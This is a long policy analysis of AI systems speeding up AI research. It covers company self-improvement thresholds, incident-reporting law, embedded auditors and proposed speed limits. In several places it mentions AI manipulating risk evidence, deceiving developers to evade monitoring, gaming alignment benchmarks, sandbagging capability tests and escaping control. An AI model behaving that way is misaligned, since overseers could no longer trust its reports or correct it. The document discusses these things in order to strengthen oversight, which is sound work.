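Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to complete ambitious research projects on security. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It would test its models' alignment systematically and write risk reports for review by at least one outside expert, but none of these measures requires it to slow down.

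Anthropic recommends more for the industry as a whole. It says a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even well-resourced states couldn't steal its models, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also warns that AI may by then be doing much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessment, so reviewers should consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these recommendations on its own.

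The policy also sets time limits. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. If a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must receive the private version within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. If AI were advancing twice as fast, it would make as much progress in those 37 days as it used to make in about ten and a half weeks, and at ten times the speed, as much as it used to make in a year.

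An earlier version of the policy, from October 2024, required a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made after pretraining. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, fourfold growth takes a little over seven months. At twice that pace, it takes less than four. Under the current schedule, assessments don't become more frequent when progress speeds up. Anthropic does have to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but it makes that decision itself.

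### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic had a stricter rule until February 2026, when it rewrote its policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe.

Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

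*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A critical post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic gave up a promise not to proceed when that would be dangerous, and asks how much the company had benefited from people who relied on that promise.

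The argument about competitors is a reasonable objection to an unconditional pause, but a less convincing reason to drop the promise in February, since Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The old rule was weak protection if the company could rewrite it at any time, but it at least gave outsiders a clear standard to hold Anthropic to.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a three-month lead would commit it to at most three months of delay. The second is when every competitor with such a model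 has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

This leaves out a close race in which some competitors are careless, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to.

### OpenAI's test of a fivefold pace

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. OpenAI must then strengthen its security. If each assistant counts as one extra researcher, reaching High doubles research labour, which by the calculation above makes software progress about 23% faster.

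OpenAI's Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would consider it met if it had a superhuman research-scientist agent or if progress became fast enough. Progress would be fast enough if OpenAI could produce a new generation of model, such as the step from o1 to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and sustain that pace "for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster time, which implies that the original step took 20 weeks. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards and security controls.

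OpenAI wrote these tests in April 2025. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its version of September 2025, also looks at both what AI can do and how fast progress has become. The company's thresholds are less specific about time than OpenAI's:

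| Threshold | What AI can do | How fast progress is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | Twice the baseline pace, observed or expected |
| OpenAI, High | Help each researcher as much as an engineer assistant | – |
| OpenAI, Critical | Outperform human research scientists | Five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |

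A company could cross Anthropic's threshold of two long before OpenAI's threshold of five. Suppose its progress was twice as fast as its baseline on 10 November 2026, and the speed-up then doubled every six months. The speed-up would reach fivefold in early July 2027. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, the company would cross OpenAI's threshold in early October, almost 11 months after Anthropic's. In between, it would make as much progress as it would have made in about three and a half years at its baseline pace.

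OpenAI's threshold comes later than Anthropic's but requires a halt, which Anthropic's does not. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI might not have to stop at all if it prepared them in advance.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator measures what a model can do, so it can give a warning before the model has changed the pace of research. A lagging indicator measures how fast progress has already been. It reflects everything that affects the pace, including bottlenecks that tests would miss, but overseers can use it only after the progress has happened.

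Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a company goes from producing a new model generation every 20 weeks to producing one every four. If OpenAI's test requires three months at the faster pace, nobody can confirm the acceleration until 1 April. By then the company has finished three new generations and made progress that would have taken about 65 weeks at the 2024 pace. If the test requires six months, nobody can confirm it until July, after two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace.

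Noise in the measurements makes the delay longer. Anthropic's models used to gain 15.7 points a year on the company's own index. If the pace doubled, a model finished one month later would be 1.3 points above the old trend, and one finished six months later would be about eight points above it. METR had a full year of faster progress to measure, but its 95% interval for the speedup still ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times, so a rule that required statistical confidence in a doubling would not have taken effect.

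Anthropic's test can take effect sooner because the company may act on forecasts as well as observations. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and a company could just as easily forecast a slowdown.

OpenAI's leading indicator, a model that already does AI research better than the best people, may give little warning. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this indicator comes too late to be a useful alarm and that OpenAI's thresholds are too permissive. The post also says that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement or specify how long "several months" is. It proposes that OpenAI stop when an independent body judges that a model's time horizon has passed two months.

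Two months is about 330 working hours. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a model would reach 330 hours around July 2027. A two-month time horizon would be a clear threshold, but METR would need enough tasks of that length to measure it, and in May it already had too few 16-hour tasks.

Companies could use earlier signs, such as the share of research that AI leads or how well it chooses experiments. These signs would be most useful if a company named in advance the level that should trigger a response.

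### METR's reviews of two risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported it.

METR criticised the staff survey that Anthropic cited and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

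METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Relying on later evidence worked in this case because the model turned out to be safe enough in this respect. Such evidence would be much less helpful if it showed that a company had been wrong. METR recommended that Anthropic improve the survey and report more leading indicators.

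Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered models as they stood on 15 July. The company said it had not crossed the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company had an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos, and had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

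METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but this time it thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible, because a warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic changed its position within three months of the August report:

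| Date | Assessment | Months since the faster period began |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic has not crossed the threshold but is less confident than before | 10 |
| Late September | Anthropic estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 | 12 |
| 2 November | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | 13 |
| 5 November | METR estimates a speed-up of about two | 13 |
| 10 November | Anthropic decides that it has crossed the threshold | 13 |

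The faster period began in October 2025, but the table doesn't prove that Anthropic was 13 months late, because the pace may have risen gradually and doubled only towards the end.

The statement of 2 November appeared in an amendment to Anthropic's share offering document, which refers to the threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, for the Chinese site DoNews, that the company had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still assessing the data. It was also considering changes to its policy that would keep people in control of AI development.

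Cotra argued four days later that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She considered METR's findings enough to meet both conditions. The policy's wording supports her on causation, since it requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be "plausible".

The doubling itself was less certain. Anthropic thought the estimate of just under two in its private August report was more likely too high than too low, according to Brinsa. METR was confident only about well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities.

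The choice of baseline could matter even more. METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy requires comparing it with the fastest pace the company sustained over at least three generations. If that pace was 20% above the average, METR's speed-up of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

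Anthropic settled the question on 10 November, in a second amendment. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based its decision on how fast it was progressing overall and on the models it expected to build next, not on anything it had seen in its existing ones. The day before, Anthropic had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't believe this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

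If METR's suspicion about the July models was right, Anthropic recognised the crossing about 17 weeks late.

Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a model that it has judged to be over the threshold. It has declared the threshold crossed, but if that reflects the company's overall pace and no current model is over the threshold, Anthropic could say that the duty doesn't apply yet. Its next report is due by about mid-February 2027. If an outside review then took the full 37 days, the public might not see the result until 19 weeks after the November decision. At double the old pace, those 19 weeks would bring as much progress as 38 weeks did before.

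The commitment to delay while in the lead could apply sooner, because it covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop". But Anthropic would need clear evidence that nobody else was close, which would be hard to find. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, OpenAI lists building an automated AI researcher among its main goals, while looking for ways to keep people involved.

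### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, currently McCandlish, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk other companies' AI already creates.

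Since April, Anthropic's trust has been able to demand an outside review of any risk report. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) notes that it didn't do so in August and thinks it should next time. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) reads the company's share-offering document as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also reads it as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, which gives decision-makers a strong reason to continue developing it.

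OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. According to the critical post on OpenAI's thresholds, self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which the company listed no outside evaluators when it released GPT-5.5.

The best argument for letting companies decide is that they have the data and can act on it quickly. When tests of Astra showed unexpectedly strong hacking skills, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities and announced this the next day. By comparison, METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. OpenAI also acted cautiously by not waiting until it was sure. *Path to Astra*, which it published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

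That decision concerned hacking, where a test can show directly that a model has a dangerous skill. Evidence that the pace of research has doubled is much more open to interpretation, and the company interpreting it is the one that would have to delay its products. An outside body could decide as quickly only if it already had the company's data when the pace began to change.

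## Reporting deadlines in law

Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had crossed its threshold. No AI law set a deadline for it to tell a government that its research had sped up. California, New York and the European Union have reporting rules for frontier developers, but their short deadlines, from 24 hours to 15 days, apply only after an incident. Regular risk reports come every few months, and a company can publish its report on a new model the day it releases the model.

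### After an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and has extra requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

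Most of these incidents involve actual harm. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody was hurt, as long as the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

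New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers the same incidents but gives companies only 72 hours to report them, or 24 if there is imminent danger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules.

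The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns this into specific deadlines for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

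| What the model helped to cause | Days to tell the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If thieves copied a model's weights but hadn't yet hurt anyone, the company would have five days to tell the AI Office, but it would have no incident deadline in California or New York.

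The authorities' powers differ more than their deadlines. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and can pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. If a large developer fails to report, the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. SB 53 gives neither the power to stop a company from using a model. In New York, the new office and the attorney general share enforcement, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The European Commission has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

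### Regular reports and notice before release

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The law doesn't set a minimum number of assessments, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's office has a reporting channel separate from the one for incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

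Companies that sign the EU code give the AI Office a Model Report on each new model by the time they release it. If the model is among their most capable on the market, they must normally update the report at least every six months. The report describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including by using other AI models. No requirement in SB 53 comes as close to covering self-improvement, but a company might not have to submit a report on a model it never releases.

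None of these reports gives the authorities much time before a release. California requires a public report before or at release, and Morrison Foerster describes New York's requirement as identical. In the EU, the Model Report can arrive up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office has received an interim report and believes the company is acting in good faith.

Authorities get some earlier notice, but it contains little about what a model can do. Signatories to the EU code must settle their general safety framework at least two weeks before release and share it with the AI Office within five business days. New York requires large developers to file a statement before they develop or operate a frontier model there. The statement covers the company's identity, contact details and ownership, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

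### When research speeds up but nothing goes wrong

A sharp acceleration of AI research isn't an incident under any of the three sets of rules. It has no victim and often no clear starting date. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons for AI from nine safety-critical industries, but like those rules, it deals with harm that has already happened.

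In California, an acceleration could still matter in three indirect ways. A large developer has to follow its own published safety framework, so it could be fined if it promised there to take precautions once its pace doubled and then failed to take them. The developer might also mention the acceleration in a quarterly summary, but only if it had assessed the resulting risk. Finally, SB 53 protects safety staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Staff can do this at any time, but they would need reasonable grounds to believe the faster pace created such a danger.

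The EU code is more explicit. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and its definition of loss of control includes risks from AI that improves AI. A company must update its Model Report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. A doubled pace could be such a reason, for example if the company had assumed its safeguards would be ready before a much more capable model arrived. But the company decides whether it is, and the code requires the update only within "a reasonable amount of time".

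### A discovery in February 2027

Suppose a company sends its regular reports to all three authorities on 1 February 2027. That afternoon, its staff find that an internal model has doubled the pace of research. The model hasn't hurt or deceived anyone, and the company has no plans to release it. Assume that New York uses California's three-month schedule and that the company includes the discovery in its next regular reports:

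| Authority | Next report due | Progress by then at a speed-up of 2 | At a speed-up of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 1 May 2027 | 6 months | 2.4 years |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | 1 May 2027 | 6 months | 2.4 years |
| EU AI Office | 1 August 2027 | 1 year | 5 years |

The last two columns convert the delay into progress at the old pace. If staff had made the discovery a day earlier, it could have gone into the reports of 1 February. But a company on a six-month schedule in California wouldn't have to report there until August either. The company wouldn't have to mention the faster pace by any of these dates if it decided that the pace didn't affect the risks it has to report on.

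The AI Office would hear sooner if the company decided that the discovery undermined its case for safety. If the update took four weeks and the company then used all five business days allowed for submitting it, the report would arrive by 8 March. By then, the company could have made ten weeks of progress at a speed-up of 2, or 50 weeks at a speed-up of 10. If the model had instead caused a serious breach of another company's network on 1 February, and its developer had learned of the breach that day, the developer would have to tell the AI Office by 6 February.

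These delays all start when the company notices the change, which may be long after it began. California officials may have learned of Anthropic's acceleration from a confidential summary before the company announced it, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

### Bills before Congress

The main bills in Congress would override SB 53. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and regular risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would replace SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. An earlier draft by two of its sponsors would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. If AI progress became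 ten times faster, those three years would bring as much progress as 30 years at the old pace.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A tenfold speedup in a company's research wouldn't meet that test by itself.

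The draft would also require independent evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator that found a serious danger on the first day of an 11-week study like METR's might therefore not have to tell the government for 80 days. By then, AI would have made more than five months' worth of normal progress at a speed-up of 2, or more than two years' worth at 10. A conscientious evaluator would report the danger sooner, but a deadline that ran from the discovery would be safer.

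Commerce would then have to make a detailed case to a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A court can act quickly in an emergency, though it might struggle with evidence as ambiguous as what METR found at Anthropic.

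The best argument for going to court is that it would stop an administration from blocking a company's model for political reasons. Hashim suspects that Anthropic had this in mind, because the executive branch had already targeted the company. He also thinks the draft's provisions on automated AI research and company security are better than the FRONTIER Act's. His most relevant objection for a period of rapid progress is that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law each time the rules needed to change. Anthropic has promised to revise the part that overrides state laws.

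No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats then won both chambers in November. Any bill that hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

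### The case for and against fixed deadlines

A company that discovers a problem often has reasons to wait before telling anyone, such as a product launch or a share sale. A fixed deadline makes delay harder to excuse, and an attorney general can prove a violation by comparing two dates. Early reporting also preserves evidence. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signs of a coming incident are often scattered across a company and easily lost or overwritten before anyone realises they matter.

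Under the EU code, companies report the basic facts first and the causes later. This is a good answer to the usual objection that early reports are unreliable, since a company may know after 72 hours that something happened but not why. SB 53 also lets companies amend their reports. A company could send a two-line notice that its pace seemed to have doubled, long before it could explain the change.

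A deadline that starts when a company discovers something it must report also gives the company a reason not to look too closely. The EU code partly deals with this by also starting the deadline when a company reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. Similar wording for the pace of research would help only if companies also had to measure that pace regularly.

A more serious weakness of fixed intervals is that each report covers more progress as AI development speeds up. If progress became ten times faster, companies would have to report every nine days to keep each report to what was previously three months of progress. It would be hard for companies to write useful reports that often and for officials to read them. Tying reports to progress, as Anthropic's old policy did by using a fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger, would make them more frequent only when necessary.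 But this would depend on companies measuring their own progress honestly, so regulators would still need a fixed deadline as a backstop.

The fixed thresholds that decide which models a law covers can also become outdated. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3 × 10^25 in a year, which is below California's threshold. If efficiency improved ten times as fast, the same model would take less than 2 × 10^21. The largest companies would probably still be covered, since they would use their chips to train better models, but smaller developers could soon build today's frontier models without reporting anything. California's Department of Technology will review the definition only once a year, and can only recommend changes.

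## Proposals for faster auditing and slower development

Overseers who learn of a jump months late can try to respond faster, or they can slow AI progress while they respond. The GovAI paper on automated AI research, published in September 2026, recommends preparing to do both. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

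The paper roughly estimates how fast software could improve if AI did all AI research and neither compute nor data ran short. Historical data on three areas of AI research suggest an average r of about 1.4, so progress would accelerate. The first doubling of training efficiency would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as today. During a 12-week assessment like METR's at Anthropic, it would then improve as much as it would in over two years at today's pace. The estimate is uncertain because in two of the three areas, the plausible range for r extends below 1, where progress would slow down instead.

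GovAI expects an intelligence explosion to move too fast for normal policymaking, so it wants governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence emerges.

### Auditors who stay inside the company

GovAI suggests that governments could require some AI companies to let independent auditors work inside them. It points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. When something changed, an embedded auditor would already have accounts, know the data and have met the staff. If an outside team would hear of a new model eight weeks late and then need 12 weeks to respond, an embedded team could avoid the eight-week delay and probably shorten the response.

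For this to work, the auditor would have to see logs of what AI agents do, records of how the company divides its compute, and models before staff start using them. GovAI thinks the strictest rules make the most sense for companies whose models are best at AI research.

In October, Anthropic voluntarily started giving a METR team employee-like access, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, and they need independence, which includes not owning shares in the company they evaluate.

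In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly concludes that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time.

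Money and law could fix much of this. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A law could give auditors access that a company can't withdraw. Social ties are harder to deal with, because many people who understand frontier models know the people who build them. A second team without such ties could check the first team's conclusions, but that would take longer.

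Companies may also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests having AI systems do some of the auditing, since it is easy to shut them down and wipe their memories afterwards. The overseers would then have to trust a model that probably came from the company under audit or one of its competitors.

### Which figures companies would report

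GovAI also wants companies to report standard indicators of research automation to governments and auditors. In July 2025, a CSET workshop brought together experts from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, who proposed indicators including these:

| Indicator | What it could show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI can complete | How close AI is to doing whole research projects | Test tasks are tidier than real ones |
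| Size and difficulty of the work staff give to AI | How much real research AI has taken over | Hard to measure consistently |
| Division of research spending among staff, AI and compute | How much value the company expects from AI's research | Companies may treat it as a secret |
| Hiring and layoffs of researchers | Which jobs the company expects AI to do | AI could sideline staff before they leave |
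| Gap between the best internal and public models | How far ahead the company is of what outsiders can test | A company may hold a model back for other reasons |
| Pace of improvement in training methods | Whether research is speeding up | Shows a change only after it has happened |

CSET considered data on the pace of improvement, task length and researchers' own impressions especially valuable and feasible to collect now. The participants also arranged research tasks in order, from engineering to running experiments, proposing ideas and finally setting strategy. How quickly AI progresses through the earlier tasks may help predict when it will be able to set strategy. CSET knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or setting strategy, though TasteVal has since tested how well a model chooses experiments.

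Better data may not settle the argument about an intelligence explosion. If AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, participants who expected rapid progress could blame the software tools and predict that AI would soon catch up. Those who expected a plateau could say that any research tasks AI took over were the easy ones. Overseers can still agree on what should trigger a response, even if they disagree about the forecast.

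GovAI asks for a breakdown of spending on human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. This would be particularly useful because it would help economists estimate r. It would also have helped outsiders who disagreed about how much of Anthropic's acceleration was due to AI.

Some CSET participants with government experience said companies were already willing to share information informally. They worried that strict legal requirements for these reports would give company lawyers more control over what officials hear, and that a fixed list of what to report would become outdated. A regulator with the power to revise the list could keep it current. But companies that share informally can stop when the information becomes embarrassing.

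Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and almost all favoured measures based on transparency. Twenty considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to reserve more of their advanced coding and research systems for internal use, which would make reporting more important. The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts, so these proportions may not hold for AI researchers in general.

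### Informing the public

Reports to a regulator don't help voters, journalists or independent scientists. METR has published a proposal for keeping people better informed about the risk of losing control of frontier AI, and has already tried one way of doing this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, it wrote a public report.

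This exercise assessed whole companies, which METR can do at regular intervals whether or not the companies release anything. In its June progress report, METR called this approach much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model when it goes public. However, the exercise was too slow to serve as an alarm, since the public report did not come out until May.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about "auditing" and "verifying" before the science can support it. Accountants can check a company's books against settled rules, but there are no such rules for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model that does well on alignment benchmarks may only have learned to game them. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence about risk, because a field can't develop good standards if it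 has to rely on private judgements.

Anthropic objects that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of compute and training are commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to withhold a training method or a way around a safeguard, but weaker reasons to withhold test results or the reasoning behind a conclusion, which outsiders need to find mistakes.

### Defining a speed limit

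More information makes overseers more likely to notice an acceleration but doesn't slow it. GovAI therefore suggests that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, which its summary calls a "speed limit". A regulator would have to choose a measure of capability, a period and a maximum increase, and say what a company must do when it reaches that maximum.

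These choices could easily determine whether a company breaks the limit. Suppose the limit were twice Anthropic's old pace of 15.7 points a year on its capabilities index. In the two months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models improved at 4.3 times that pace, so the company would have broken a limit applied over any two-month period. METR's main estimate for the year to October 2026 was 1.9 times the old pace, which would have kept Anthropic just within a yearly limit. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same year gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, so a company near the limit could choose a method that showed it had complied.

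A company could also train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models on research tasks, which should bring out hidden skills, and by having AI review the company's research. A more basic problem is that nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it exists, so a company might have to finish a model and then leave it unused for months to obey the limit.

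Field and colleagues' interviewees were divided on "red lines", fixed limits that trigger a major response when a company crosses them. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. Another doubted that anyone could verify that companies were obeying. A third called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That trustworthiness would be valuable when nobody had time to argue about evidence. A crude speed limit might work best as a trigger for slowing down while auditors investigate.

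### Limiting research compute

The AI Futures Project first proposes a simple temporary pause, in which companies must use all their compute to run existing models for customers. Its longer-term version would require them to use at least, for example, 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Compute is easier to measure than capability, and auditors could check how a company used its chips without having to judge how dangerous a model was.

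They would need a way to tell safety research from capabilities research, which overlap. The AI Futures Project's answer is to make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

The size of the slowdown can be estimated from Davidson and Houlden's model. Suppose a company used to spend half its compute on research. It now has 5%, and the AI Futures Project assumes that safety work adds as much capability as another 5% would, so the company has a fifth of what it had. If AI does all the research, the company can run only a fifth as many AI researchers and a fifth as many experiments. With Davidson and Houlden's median value of 0.6 for λ, software progress would slow by a factor of

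5^0.6 ≈ 2.6

A tenfold speed-up would fall to about fourfold. The company could also keep buying chips, and if its total compute tripled every year, its 10% share would be as large as the original half in about a year and a half.

A fixed percentage therefore does little to slow an explosion. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that most of the extra time would come while models were still relatively weak, even though time is more valuable later, when the risks are higher and AI can do more of the safety work. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof makes a similar criticism of pauses and prefers limits on research compute that governments can adjust, combined with a deployment tax based on capability.

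Another option from the AI Futures Project is to let companies use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. Each round of the improvement loop would then take at least nine months, however fast the research became. Outsiders would probably also get to use a model before it helped build its successor. Auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as AI research, and this could be difficult when the same model writes code for the whole company.

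The AI Futures Project would ideally like to limit risk itself. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would require it to stay below a maximum, such as 1% a month. That is a remarkably high risk to permit. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. With three companies each running a 1% risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

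1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

If slower development stretched the same period to three years, the total would rise to 66%. A monthly limit would have to fall as development slowed, or the extra time would add to the danger.

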